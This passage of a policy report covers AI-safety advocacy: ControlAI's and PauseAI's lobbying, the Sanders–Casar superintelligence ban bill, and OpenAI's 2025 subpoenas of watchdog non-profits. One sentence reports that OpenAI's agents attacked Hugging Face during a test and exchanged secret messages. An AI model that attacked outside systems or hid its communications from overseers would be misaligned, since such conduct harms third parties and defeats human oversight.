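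California's example probably mattered more to governors than to legislators. In New York, it gave Hochul a tested model that she could sign and a weaker text to substitute for the one the legislature had passed. A modest law in one state can therefore make a weak bill easier to pass in another, but it can also weaken a stronger one. Illinois shows that this weakening effect is not always decisive.

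Many critics think that laws like SB 53 are too weak to matter. Revanur partly agrees, because many leading companies were already publishing safety plans, but she thinks the larger benefit is that well-resourced states are learning to regulate AI and could act quickly if Congress does not. That benefit is still mostly a hope, since California's emergency office does not have to produce its first yearly incident report until January 1, 2027, the day New York's law takes effect. If extremely dangerous systems arrive soon, the state offices may not be ready.

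Congress could also adopt California's modest standard, which Encode helped write, for the whole country and forbid states to go beyond it. Illinois would then lose its audit requirement. In November 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation argued against such a law in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard*, citing the judgment of Newsom's experts that "transparency alone is insufficient."

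Revanur agrees that SB 53 would be inadequate as a federal law, but says Congress might have produced something worse if the states had done nothing, perhaps a voluntary scheme or one that ignored internal deployment. State laws also give opponents of preemption bargaining power, because they can refuse any federal law that protects people in those states less than their current laws do. She would want a federal law to go further than Illinois's and to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, enough resources.

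The Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 2026 gives her some support, because it offered safety advocates better terms than the 2025 moratorium had. But this bargaining power lasts only as long as Encode and its allies can block a bad bill. If they lose a single vote in Congress, they could lose the laws in all three states.

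## ControlAI and PauseAI: open campaigns against superintelligence

ControlAI and PauseAI think there is no time for Encode's gradual approach. They openly call for an international halt to developing superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human ability in nearly all intellectual work. ControlAI relies mainly on paid staff who brief lawmakers one at a time, while PauseAI relies mainly on volunteers who protest and lobby locally.

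### ControlAI's origins, staff and money

Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI in Britain in October 2023. He had led policy work at Conjecture, a London company that researches AI safety. Conjecture co-founder Connor Leahy is now ControlAI's US director. Another co-founder, Gabriel Alfour, later wrote ControlAI's main funding appeal, *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, with Miotti and Amadori.

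ControlAI ran three campaigns in quick succession before mid-2024, including one against deepfakes. Since the end of 2024 it has worked only on the risk of human extinction from superintelligence. Miotti and his co-authors count it as a failure if staff spend time on job losses or autonomous weapons. They fear that a public with only a vague dislike of AI would accept half-measures. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) made the opposite choice and took on a wide range of AI issues.

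ControlAI is a non-profit company in Britain and a 501(c)(4) in the United States, according to its *About Us* page. It had between 9 and 15 full-time employees during 2025 and early 2026. Its American arm does not have to name its donors. ControlAI's entry in the Bundestag's lobby register (2026), which gives a Washington address, lists gifts as its main source of funds for February to December 2025 but does not show the group's total budget.

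By a rough estimate, ControlAI's yearly budget is probably in the low millions of dollars. Fourteen employees at an assumed $150,000 each would cost $2.1 million a year. ControlAI also says people have seen its messages about 200 million times. Buying that many views at $9 per thousand, the average YouTube price it cites, would cost $1.8 million, but ControlAI did not pay for every view.

ControlAI wants to spend $50 million a year, the figure in the appeal's title. The money would pay for about 18 people to brief Congress, six to work on state legislatures, $16 million of advertising, and campaigns in the other G7 countries.

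### How ControlAI persuades a lawmaker

ControlAI developed its method in the British Parliament. Leticia García Martínez, a policy adviser who led many of the early briefings, describes it in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. At first she looked for politicians with a known interest in AI, but this was slow, so she began writing to others without an introduction. She followed up relentlessly and found that nobody got angry. Members of Parliament had few staff, and many welcomed a 45-minute lesson where they could ask basic questions.

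She opens a briefing by handing the lawmaker the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction, whose signatories include the heads of the companies building the technology. She relies on their names because a lobbyist has little authority to claim that AI could kill everyone. Then she explains why the signatories are worried. Developers train a model on data instead of writing its behavior line by line, so even they understand little of how it works. She compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must prove them safe before the public uses them. She also brings opinion polls and newspaper articles to show that voters care.

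Some objections come from experience with weak chatbots. One staff member told García Martínez that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes. Other objections rest on trust in institutions. One parliamentarian insisted that a company's board would stop any dangerous project. García Martínez advised asking in response whether boards always prevent harm.

At the end of the briefing, ControlAI asks the lawmaker to sign a short public statement and suggest a colleague to meet next. It publishes the signatories' names. As the list grows, other lawmakers become less afraid that signing will make them look eccentric. The number of signatories also gives junior staff something concrete to try to increase.

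ControlAI then asks supportive lawmakers to make their own declarations in a speech, article or interview. It counts a declaration only if it briefed the lawmaker first and the lawmaker refers to AI extinction risk or to preventing superintelligence. By its own count, British lawmakers had made 21 such declarations by the spring of 2026.

The last step is action in Parliament. On January 29, 2026, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened a House of Lords debate on an international moratorium on superintelligence and thanked ControlAI for its support, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). In September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in Britain. ControlAI had written it with a parliamentary lawyer, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* noted that such bills rarely become law without the government's support.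 Still, ControlAI got its own text before a legislature, which the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) never managed with its full model bill.

ControlAI buys advertisements and works with video creators, some of them paid, to reach the public. Viewers can use an online tool to email or call their representatives. ControlAI says about 30,000 people have sent more than 200,000 messages this way. It has about 180,000 email subscribers, and around 2 percent of them act on a typical request.

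Two percent of 180,000 is 3,600 people. If about three-quarters of them live in the United States, as the mailing list suggests, a typical request produces messages from roughly six people in each House district, which a congressional office could easily miss. With more money, ControlAI wants to expand the list to 2 million and focus on selected states.

### What ControlAI's figures show

All the figures in this table come from ControlAI or from people who work with it.

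| Period | Lawmakers briefed | British supporters | Share who signed after a briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 to mid-May 2025 | Over 70, all in the UK | Not stated | About 1 in 3 |
| December 2024 to January 2026 | Over 200 in all countries | Over 110 | About 1 in 2 in the UK |
| To March 2026 | 279 in all countries, plus more than 90 US congressional offices | Over 110 | About 1 in 2 in the UK |
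| To May 5, 2026 | More than 160 meetings in the UK | 125 | 48.5% in the UK |

The middle two rows come from Miotti's *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026). The last row comes from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author. Both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that some ControlAI staff helped found, and they disclosed this conflict of interest.

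The conversion rate covers only lawmakers who accepted a meeting and did not already support the campaign. Lawmakers who accept are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the email, so the rate does not mean that half of Parliament would sign. Even if all 160 meetings were with different potential supporters, a rate of 48.5 percent would produce only about 78 of the 125 signatures. The other lawmakers signed by email or before their meeting began. lgonza credits constituents' emails with five to ten signatures.

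Torchbearer compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and found that it recruited lawmakers unusually fast. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, gained about 45 supporters a year in Parliament. ControlAI gained 125 in sixteen months, or about 94 a year, but 32 of them sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Without them, the rate is about 70 a year, which is still fast for three people working on a subject most lawmakers had barely heard of.

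But the statement is milder than ControlAI's own goal. Lawmakers who sign it acknowledge that AI experts and company heads have warned of extinction, and that superintelligence would threaten national and global security. They call on the government to keep "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems," but do not ask for a ban. The signatures are good evidence that politicians will sign a warning about extinction, but weaker evidence that they would vote to stop AI development.

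ControlAI has also had much less contact than the AI industry with the ministers who would negotiate a treaty. By lgonza's count, British transparency records for late 2024 through 2025 list at least 530 AI-related ministerial meetings with the industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. The comparison is somewhat unfair because ControlAI concentrated on ordinary members of Parliament and also briefed the prime minister's office. Its theory is that pressure from enough lawmakers and voters will eventually make ministers act, but this has not happened yet.

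### Expansion to Washington

ControlAI began briefing Congress in mid-2025 and later registered a Washington organization, Control AI US, as a federal lobbyist. By spring 2026, ControlAI had met 18 members of Congress and more than 90 congressional offices, with the equivalent of about one person working full-time. Miotti and colleagues said these meetings had taken five months, while lgonza said nine.

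In an early job advertisement, *Policy Advisor / Senior Policy Advisor*, ControlAI sought someone to work directly with Republican members and the national security community. The CAIS Action Fund appeals to the same people with proposals on chips and American leadership. ControlAI asks them to support a global ban, which it says must also bind China.

The American figures are for meetings and do not show how many members of Congress agreed to support a prohibition, so they are weaker evidence of persuasion than the British figures.

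ControlAI is also setting up local chapters in the United States. ControlAI's Amadori wrote that the chapters' volunteers would raise public awareness and brief their own federal representatives. PauseAI US had already been doing this work for several years.

### PauseAI and PauseAI US

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, started PauseAI in the spring of 2023, soon after the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. It held its first protest that May outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. In May 2024 its supporters demonstrated in several countries before an AI summit in Seoul. PauseAI holds legal protests, unlike Stop AI, a separate group that has blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices.

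The movement depends on volunteer organizers. Longterm Wiki counts PauseAI groups in more than 30 cities. Chapters take few resources and can start wherever someone is willing to run one, but their number is weak evidence of how many members are active or how often they meet politicians.

PauseAI wants governments to agree on a treaty that would halt the training of the most powerful general-purpose models. An international agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities would enforce it. The pause would last until researchers knew how to make such systems safe and the public had democratic control over them. PauseAI wants the treaty to apply to every country so that one country's restraint does not help its rivals.

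Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology, founded PauseAI US as a separate organization. She worked at the research group Rethink Priorities before she began organizing protests in San Francisco in 2023. PauseAI US trains members to contact their representatives and meet with congressional staff, often at a nearby district office. These volunteers may know less about AI than professional lobbyists, but they can vote for or against the member of Congress they are lobbying, and their visits cost the organization almost nothing.

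Volunteer lobbying is useful for PauseAI US because it is a 501(c)(3) and must limit its lobbying. The section 501(h) limits apply only to spending, so a charity that opts into them can send any number of volunteers to congressional offices if the volunteers cover their own expenses.

PauseAI US has only a few paid staff and depends on donations. Volunteers do so much of its work that its budget is a poorer measure of its activity than ControlAI's is. But volunteers come and go, and a national office cannot easily direct what they say. Encode gave up on mass volunteer campaigns partly because they took so much effort to organize.

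Protesters can also help groups that ask for less. If some people are demanding a global halt, a legislator may see mandatory audits as a reasonable compromise. Social scientists call this a radical flank effect. Protesters can instead hurt these groups if opponents associate every safety proposal with the most extreme demand. Nobody has measured which effect PauseAI has had on American AI bills.

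### The Statement on Superintelligence

The idea of a ban gained a much larger public following in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence. Signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was both broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support for it. There is no public evidence that ControlAI or PauseAI helped write the statement.

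The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, President Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who had advised Presidents Obama and Biden. Tens of thousands of members of the public also signed. By 2026 a volunteer's *Cheat Sheet* for meetings with legislators put the total at more than 136,000.

The newer statement asked for far more than the 2023 extinction statement, and none of the three AI company heads who had signed the earlier one signed it. ControlAI still opens its briefings with the 2023 statement, whose signatories make the warning harder to dismiss.

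Agreeing on a conditional ban was also easier than agreeing on how to enforce one. The signatories did not say how governments would recognize superintelligence before someone had built it or who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, and a bill has to specify both.

### The ban bill in Congress

On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. Sanders introduced the Senate bill on September 23, and Casar the House version the next day.

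The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 calculations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The threshold in California's SB 53 is ten times that amount. During the pause, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or release one that was not yet public. Individuals who recklessly violated some provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. The United States would also seek international agreements to stop superintelligence everywhere.

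The bill's definition of superintelligence changed between its announcement and its introduction. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, covered AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor might have argued that this included systems already on sale. *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a later press release reprinted by the Orlando Advocate, instead covers AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover systems capable of disempowering humanity.

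ControlAI's British bill would ban AI systems that can seriously damage national security because they can displace or evade human authorities. This definition is closer to the danger the campaigners fear than one based on comparisons with human intelligence, but an official would still have to judge a system's abilities before it used them.

ControlAI says it has written draft bills for Britain and the United States, and has told reporters that it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans. No public evidence shows that ControlAI wrote the Sanders–Casar bill. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the sponsors' first announcement, published by Bernie Sanders's Senate office, does not credit any advocacy group. PauseAI has no documented part in the drafting either.

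In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to impose a moratorium on AI data centers, according to his Senate office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. ControlAI says on its website that it does not support such moratoriums, because they do not address extinction risk.

Other organizations have publicly supported the ban. The Future of Life Institute organized the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington in mid-September, where both of the bill's sponsors spoke in favor of the ban. The environmental group Food & Water Watch asked the public to support the bill in its petition *Congress: Sponsor the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

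The technology think tank ITIF criticized the proposal the day it was announced. In ITIF's *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation* (2026), its president, Daniel Castro, argued that more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower families' costs. Supporters of a ban reply that specialized systems could provide many of those benefits. Their reply answers only part of his objection, because the pause would also stop work on general-purpose models that nobody considers superintelligent.

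### Does asking for a ban end the meeting?

CAIP's director, Jason Green-Lowe, had found that proposing a global moratorium ended meetings with congressional offices, while proposing audits did not. Miotti and colleagues think advocates cause much of this resistance by softening their message. They say politicians doubt the sincerity of someone who believes everyone may die but mentions it only once, in a joint statement. In their experience, a single honest conversation is often enough to win support.

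These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Green-Lowe was also frank about catastrophic risk, and politicians listened to his staff until they brought up a moratorium. ControlAI's best results come from a statement that describes the risk just as bluntly but asks for regulation. Both experiences suggest that politicians will listen to a warning about extinction, but they don't show how many will keep listening when asked to ban the technology.

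ControlAI makes that request anyway, arguing that only people who understand the danger will accept the sacrifices needed to prevent it. Its leaders admit that a ban would significantly slow general-purpose AI and mean giving up economic and military advantages. They still expect less resistance than on issues such as abortion, because almost nobody wants to risk extinction. They put their chance of achieving an international ban at about 10 percent with $50 million a year and about 30 percent with $500 million.

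Readers of *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, a forum post about the plan, challenged those numbers. One pointed out that the supporting footnote describes the probabilities as "mostly" gut feeling, and asked why the higher figure was 30 percent rather than 3 or 0.3. Another thought the main obstacle was conflicting interests rather than ignorance.

The second objection is more serious. Everyone may want to avoid extinction, but people disagree about how likely it is and would lose different things under a ban. An AI company's shareholders could lose a fortune, and a military planner might fear a rival that cheats. Explaining the risk may persuade some of them, but it would not remove their reasons to resist.

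Events in 2026 made a ban much easier to discuss. García Martínez had found that politicians' dull experiences with chatbots kept them from taking the danger seriously, and that real examples of worrying behavior helped. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test, and Sanders and Casar cited the agents' secret messages when they announced the bill. In September, the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development. Advocates of a halt can now cite both events and a formally introduced bill.

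So far, the bill's supporters in Congress all sit with the Democrats, including Sanders, Casar and Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor in the House. Trump told the United Nations that his administration would "only encourage superintelligence," according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, although he seemed to be using the word as a new name for AI in general. He had already called the claim that AI would destroy the world a hoax. His statements make a ban an awkward thing to ask of the Republican offices that ControlAI most wants to reach.

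Some conservatives are interested. Bannon and the Tennessee Republican Marsha Blackburn were on the program of the Pro-Human Assembly, according to Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026). But the proposals with sponsors from both parties would do less than these campaigns want. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* describes two of them. One would require developers to keep a way to shut their systems down, and the other, the Obernolte–Trahan bill, deals with outside assessments of AI companies.

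In November 2026 the pause and ban bills were both still in committee, so Green-Lowe's choice to pursue audits still looks better for a group that wants a law soon. But his warning that talk of a ban ends the conversation no longer holds for every congressional office. That month, Ansari urged Democrats to put the pause and the ban at the top of their agenda from the first day of the new Congress.

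## Watchdog groups and OpenAI's subpoenas of 2025

Watchdog groups judge AI companies by promises the companies have already made, so they can start work without waiting for Congress. The Midas Project was doing this in 2025 with a single employee, and its work drew it into a much larger fight over OpenAI's plan to become a more conventional business. That August, OpenAI began sending subpoenas, which are legal demands for records or testimony, to its opponents in that fight.

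### How watchdogs try to change companies

A watchdog compares what a company promised with what it did and publishes the difference. It can't punish anyone, so it relies on others to act. Reporters can embarrass the company in front of its customers and employees. Regulators may investigate, investors may worry about the legal risk, and a court may accept a broken promise as evidence.

The method works best on specific promises, such as publishing a test report when a model is released, because anyone can check whether the company kept them. Nobody can prove that a company broke a general promise to take safety seriously. However, a company can protect itself by promising less. The watchdog also has to find someone with the power and the will to act, which was harder before California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

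### The Midas Project

Tyler Johnston, who had worked in animal advocacy at The Humane League and the Good Food Institute, started the Midas Project in early 2024. Animal-welfare groups often pick one food company, demand a specific pledge, such as a switch to cage-free eggs, and campaign publicly until the company agrees. They then check whether it keeps the pledge. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Johnston discussed using these tactics on AI companies.

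Johnston's first target was Cognition, a fast-growing startup that makes autonomous coding agents. Johnston (2024) wrote in *Announcing The Midas Project* that the company had told the public virtually nothing about whether it would check its products for misuse and other risks. He wanted it to test for dangerous capabilities. Cognition did publish an acceptable use policy, which only tells customers what they may not do with a product. Johnston conceded that the campaign had not been strong enough.

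He was equally frank in late 2024, when he appealed for donations on the charity platform Manifund. By then, the Midas Project had worked for about half a year on less than $25,000, with help from volunteers. It had co-led a petition against OpenAI, built a tool that monitors changes in companies' safety policies, and set up an online activism platform with about 60 users. It had about $50,000 in the bank and in pending grants, enough for a year. Its largest institutional grant was $31,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Johnston wanted another $119,000, mainly to hire people.

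He thought companies would ignore a campaign until it reached a certain size, and said he might close the group rather than run it below that size indefinitely. He also said some institutional funders found such adversarial work hard to support because of the reputational risk and the legal risk, which the subpoenas later confirmed.

The Midas Project took in less than $75,000 in 2024, and Johnston was still its only employee in October 2025, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025).

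### The OpenAI Files

The group's best-known investigation concerned OpenAI's legal structure. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research lab and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. Microsoft invested $1 billion and agreed to cap its profits at 100 times that sum. In late 2024 investors put in another $6.6 billion, which would convert to debt unless OpenAI became a more traditional business with no cap on profits, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*.

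In December 2024 OpenAI said it planned to make the subsidiary a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises* reported. Such a corporation must consider society's interests as well as its shareholders', but its board decides how to weigh them.

In June 2025 the Midas Project and another watchdog, the Tech Oversight Project, released *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page account of how OpenAI had changed since its founding. In its announcement, the Tech Oversight Project said the report covered broken promises, safety compromises, conflicts of interest and concerns about the company's leaders. The sources included confidential conversations with former employees and others close to OpenAI.

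The profit cap is an example of such a comparison. In 2019 OpenAI said that returns above the cap would belong to the non-profit, to use for the benefit of humanity. Five years later it was planning to issue ordinary shares with no cap. Readers could check both facts against OpenAI's own statements, without trusting an anonymous source.

The investigation led to an open letter that summer, organized by the Midas Project and signed by more than 10,000 people, asking OpenAI to be transparent about its restructuring. OpenAI had already made the largest change to its plan in May 2025, a month before *The OpenAI Files* was released, by announcing that the non-profit would keep control of the business after all. The report and the letter could still have affected the details, because the company was negotiating with state officials until late October.

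### The campaign over OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. State attorneys general supervise charities on behalf of the public. Private critics usually have no right to sue a charity for abandoning its purpose, so most campaigners focused on persuading these two officials.

Some groups objected because they feared that shareholders would push the company to take more risks with advanced AI, while others cared mainly about who would own and control a charity's assets.

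| Campaign | Groups involved | Main request |
|---|---|---|
| Not For Private Gain | Encode, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, former OpenAI employees | That the attorneys general stop the conversion and keep the non-profit in control |
| Appeals by California charities | The San Francisco Foundation and others | That California's attorney general protect the charity's assets, under independent governance |
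| *The OpenAI Files* | The Midas Project, the Tech Oversight Project | More accountability from OpenAI's leaders |
| An Open Letter to OpenAI | The Midas Project, Encode | That OpenAI be transparent about its plans |
| Online petition | Ekō, which campaigns against corporate abuses | That OpenAI keep its non-profit mission |

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) is a small group that uses the law to try to reduce risks from new technology. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, is a former corporate litigator. A group like LASST can turn a broken promise into a legal argument that an attorney general or a judge has to answer, which a typical watchdog can't do.

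The San Francisco Foundation, which makes grants to local charities, compared OpenAI's plan with earlier fights over non-profit health-care organizations in California that became businesses, the Chronicle of Philanthropy reported. When Blue Cross of California converted in the 1990s, for example, two independent foundations received more than $3 billion. The San Francisco Foundation wanted to know how much of the new company OpenAI's charity would own, and who would run that charity.

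Meanwhile, Elon Musk, who had helped found OpenAI and now owned a competitor, xAI, was trying to stop the conversion in federal court. He had sued in August 2024, according to an order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025). Encode, then a team of three working on SB 53, filed an amicus brief (an outsider's advice to the court on a legal question) arguing that blocking the conversion would serve the public interest. Delaware's attorney general also filed a brief.

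In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the conversion but offered an early trial, O'Brien and Ortutay reported.

### What OpenAI conceded

OpenAI signed a memorandum with California's attorney general on October 27, 2025, and Delaware's attorney general also accepted the restructuring. Under the agreement:

- The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the new company and owns about 26 percent of its stock.
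- The Foundation had a year to add a director who does not also sit on the company's board.
- The company's directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders' financial interests when they decide on safety and security.
- A safety committee of the Foundation can stop the release of a model.

The campaigners got their most important demand, non-profit control of OpenAI, but the non-profit is not independent, because almost the same people sit on its board and the company's. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the two bodies were tied together "not just at the hips but at the ankles."

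OpenAI also dropped the profit cap. The charity would have received all profits above the cap, but now it owns about a quarter of the company instead. It gains from this exchange if OpenAI becomes moderately profitable and loses if OpenAI becomes extremely profitable, as its founders once thought possible.

The two attorneys general probably did more than anyone else to win these terms, because OpenAI needed their consent. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it had also listened to civic leaders, so the campaign deserves some of the credit, though nobody outside the negotiations can say how much.

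### Who received subpoenas

OpenAI's legal basis for the subpoenas was its own claims against Musk. In February 2025 he led a $97.4 billion offer to buy OpenAI, and in April the company filed counterclaims alleging that he was harassing it (OpenAI, 2025). Court documents later showed that he had approached Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, about financing the purchase (Rogelberg, 2025). In early August the judge let OpenAI's harassment claims proceed (Malay Mail, 2025).

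A party to a federal lawsuit can subpoena documents from outsiders who may have relevant evidence. Its lawyers can issue the subpoena without a judge's approval. If the recipient objects in writing, the party has to ask a court to enforce the subpoena.

At least seven non-profits had said by October 20, 2025, that they had received subpoenas.

| Recipient | Date | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin | August | A sheriff's deputy brought Calvin's to his home; Encode received its own |
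| The Midas Project and Tyler Johnston | August 19 | A process server went to Johnston's home in Oklahoma; both subpoenas then came by email |
| The Future of Life Institute and its president, Max Tegmark | Tegmark in August, the institute on October 2 | Not public |
| Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity | By September | Not public |
| LASST | By October | Not public |
| Ekō | By October | Not public |
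| San Francisco Foundation | By October | Not public |

The visit to Calvin's home drew the most attention. He and his wife were sitting down to dinner when the deputy arrived, and he told Field he was so surprised that he gave the deputy a fist bump. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that deputies often work part-time delivering legal papers and that this one had phoned ahead to arrange a time.

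### The documents OpenAI wanted

Kwon published the list of nine demands to Encode, and the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced them all in *OpenAI #15*. Six concerned Musk and his associates, Meta, the Future of Life Institute or bids to buy OpenAI. They covered, for example, any role Musk had in founding Encode, any money he had given it, and any help he had given with the open letter.

OpenAI did not limit the other three to Musk or any other competitor. It wanted:

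- documents showing every source of Encode's funding, with names, amounts and dates
- all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance or possible changes to it
- all documents and communications about SB 53 or how the bill might affect OpenAI

The last of these caused the most outrage, because SB 53 was still before the California legislature when the subpoena arrived. Calvin had been discussing the bill with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. The bill included whistleblower protections, so some of these people might have had good reason to keep their names from the company.

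OpenAI demanded that the Midas Project hand over a list of all its funders and everything it had about OpenAI's governance and investors, but did not ask about SB 53. Johnston said complying would have revealed every journalist, congressional office and former employee he had talked to about the restructuring. OpenAI's demands to LASST reportedly included all of that group's documents on SB 1047 and on AB 501, a California bill that might have barred the conversion.

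### Did Musk fund OpenAI's critics?

Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know whether its critics were working with competitors. He found it suspicious that a safety group had sided with Musk, and said Encode had not fully disclosed its funding. He later made the same argument about groups that had not filed briefs, saying some, "suddenly newly formed like the Midas Project," had backed Musk's opposition to the restructuring. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, said the company wanted to learn whether the groups' donors owned stakes in its competitors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

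Encode, the Midas Project and the San Francisco Foundation denied any connection to Musk. Johnston said that if OpenAI had simply asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish." Bell said her foundation had told OpenAI in a meeting months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk.

Some of OpenAI's evidence was weak. It suspected a link between Musk and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity partly because the coalition's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place. The elderly couple who owned the house explained that the street used to be called Tesla Street. Kwon's remark about the Midas Project was also misleading. Johnston announced the project in June 2024, two months before Musk filed his lawsuit, though Musk had filed and dropped an earlier one that year.

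Still, OpenAI had reason to wonder about the Future of Life Institute, which had received money from Musk early on and later donated to Encode. That may be why OpenAI named the institute in its demands to Encode. But Musk's donations were about a decade old by then, and the institute no longer needed them.

Jaan Tallinn is a better answer than Musk to O'Leary's question about competitors. Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic and is the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has supported both Encode and the Midas Project. The fund publishes its grants, so OpenAI could have found this link without a subpoena. A $31,000 grant is weak evidence that a competitor was directing the Midas Project's work.

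No public evidence shows that Musk funded or directed these groups' campaigns against the restructuring. Most of them had obvious reasons of their own to oppose it.

### Criticism of the subpoenas

Calvin waited until Governor Newsom had signed SB 53 before he told his story, because he didn't want a quarrel between Encode and OpenAI to distract from the bill. On October 10, 2025, he posted a long thread on X accusing OpenAI of using the Musk lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

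Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, responded the same day. At what he called a possible risk to his whole career, he wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that OpenAI must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one." He agreed that Musk was out to get OpenAI but thought the company could fight him on public matters. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, criticized what she called dishonesty and intimidation in OpenAI's policy work, according to Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*.

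Kwon called the subpoenas a routine step in litigation and said demands for "all" documents were standard opening language, which lawyers on both sides then negotiate down. He also said OpenAI had never opposed SB 53 and had only suggested ways to align it with other rules. In a letter to Newsom, however, OpenAI had asked California to treat a company as compliant if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had joined a framework such as the European Union's code of practice for AI. Calvin argued that this could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from much of the law.

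Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI, gave the most detailed reply. He pointed out that filing an amicus brief does not make an organization a party to a case, and said companies very rarely subpoena non-profits for doing so. Encode had also stated in its brief who funded it. LASST, Ekō and the Midas Project had not filed briefs, but like Encode they had campaigned against the restructuring. Page accepted that OpenAI could seek evidence of harassment by Musk if its requests were narrow and well-founded, but he thought these were neither. He had a side in the dispute, since he had worked on the Not For Private Gain letter with some of the subpoenaed groups.

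James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell who was not involved, also found it hard to see how the groups' funding was relevant to the lawsuit. He told Field that such demands might suit a fight between giant companies but were "really oppressive" when aimed at non-profits.

The journalist Timothy Lee suggested a less sinister explanation, that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. This is plausible for the original demands, since lawyers often ask for far more than they expect to get. It explains Kwon's response less well, because he defended the subpoenas at length when he could have apologized for the demand about SB 53. Whatever OpenAI intended, it demanded its critics' private discussions of a bill that would regulate it, and nobody has shown how those discussions would have helped its case against Musk.

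### What the court decided

No court is known to have ruled on whether the non-profits had to comply. Encode objected in writing and turned over nothing. Calvin said OpenAI never replied, and Kwon confirmed in October that the period for collecting evidence had ended. Johnston's lawyer told him that the demands were unreasonable and he did not have to produce everything.

The court did restrict OpenAI's search for evidence more generally. In August 2025 a judge who had allowed the company to investigate Musk's bid reconsidered after "having seen the scope" of its requests. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that on August 29 a magistrate judge blocked further inquiry into the offer and any role Meta and Zuckerberg played, ruling that it would have to wait. The bid and Meta's possible role were among the subjects that best connected the subpoenas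 to the lawsuit. OpenAI still subpoenaed the Future of Life Institute about five weeks after the ruling.

The lawsuit went to trial in 2026. The jury had to decide whether OpenAI's leaders had lied to Musk about keeping a non-profit structure when he donated $38 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Elon Musk’s Ketamine Use Can’t Be Probed in OpenAI Fraud Trial*. OpenAI won, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* noted in May 2026. The win did not settle whether OpenAI's subpoenas to Musk's supposed allies were proper.

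### What the subpoenas cost, and the publicity they brought

A subpoena costs a small group money whether it complies, by searching years of emails and messages, or pays lawyers to fight it. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. A $20,000 bill would have taken more than a quarter of what the Midas Project raised in 2024.

Johnston also tried to buy insurance against future legal costs, but every insurer he approached refused. At least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. The lack of coverage may be the most lasting damage, since a watchdog that criticizes rich companies by name is likely to face legal threats again.

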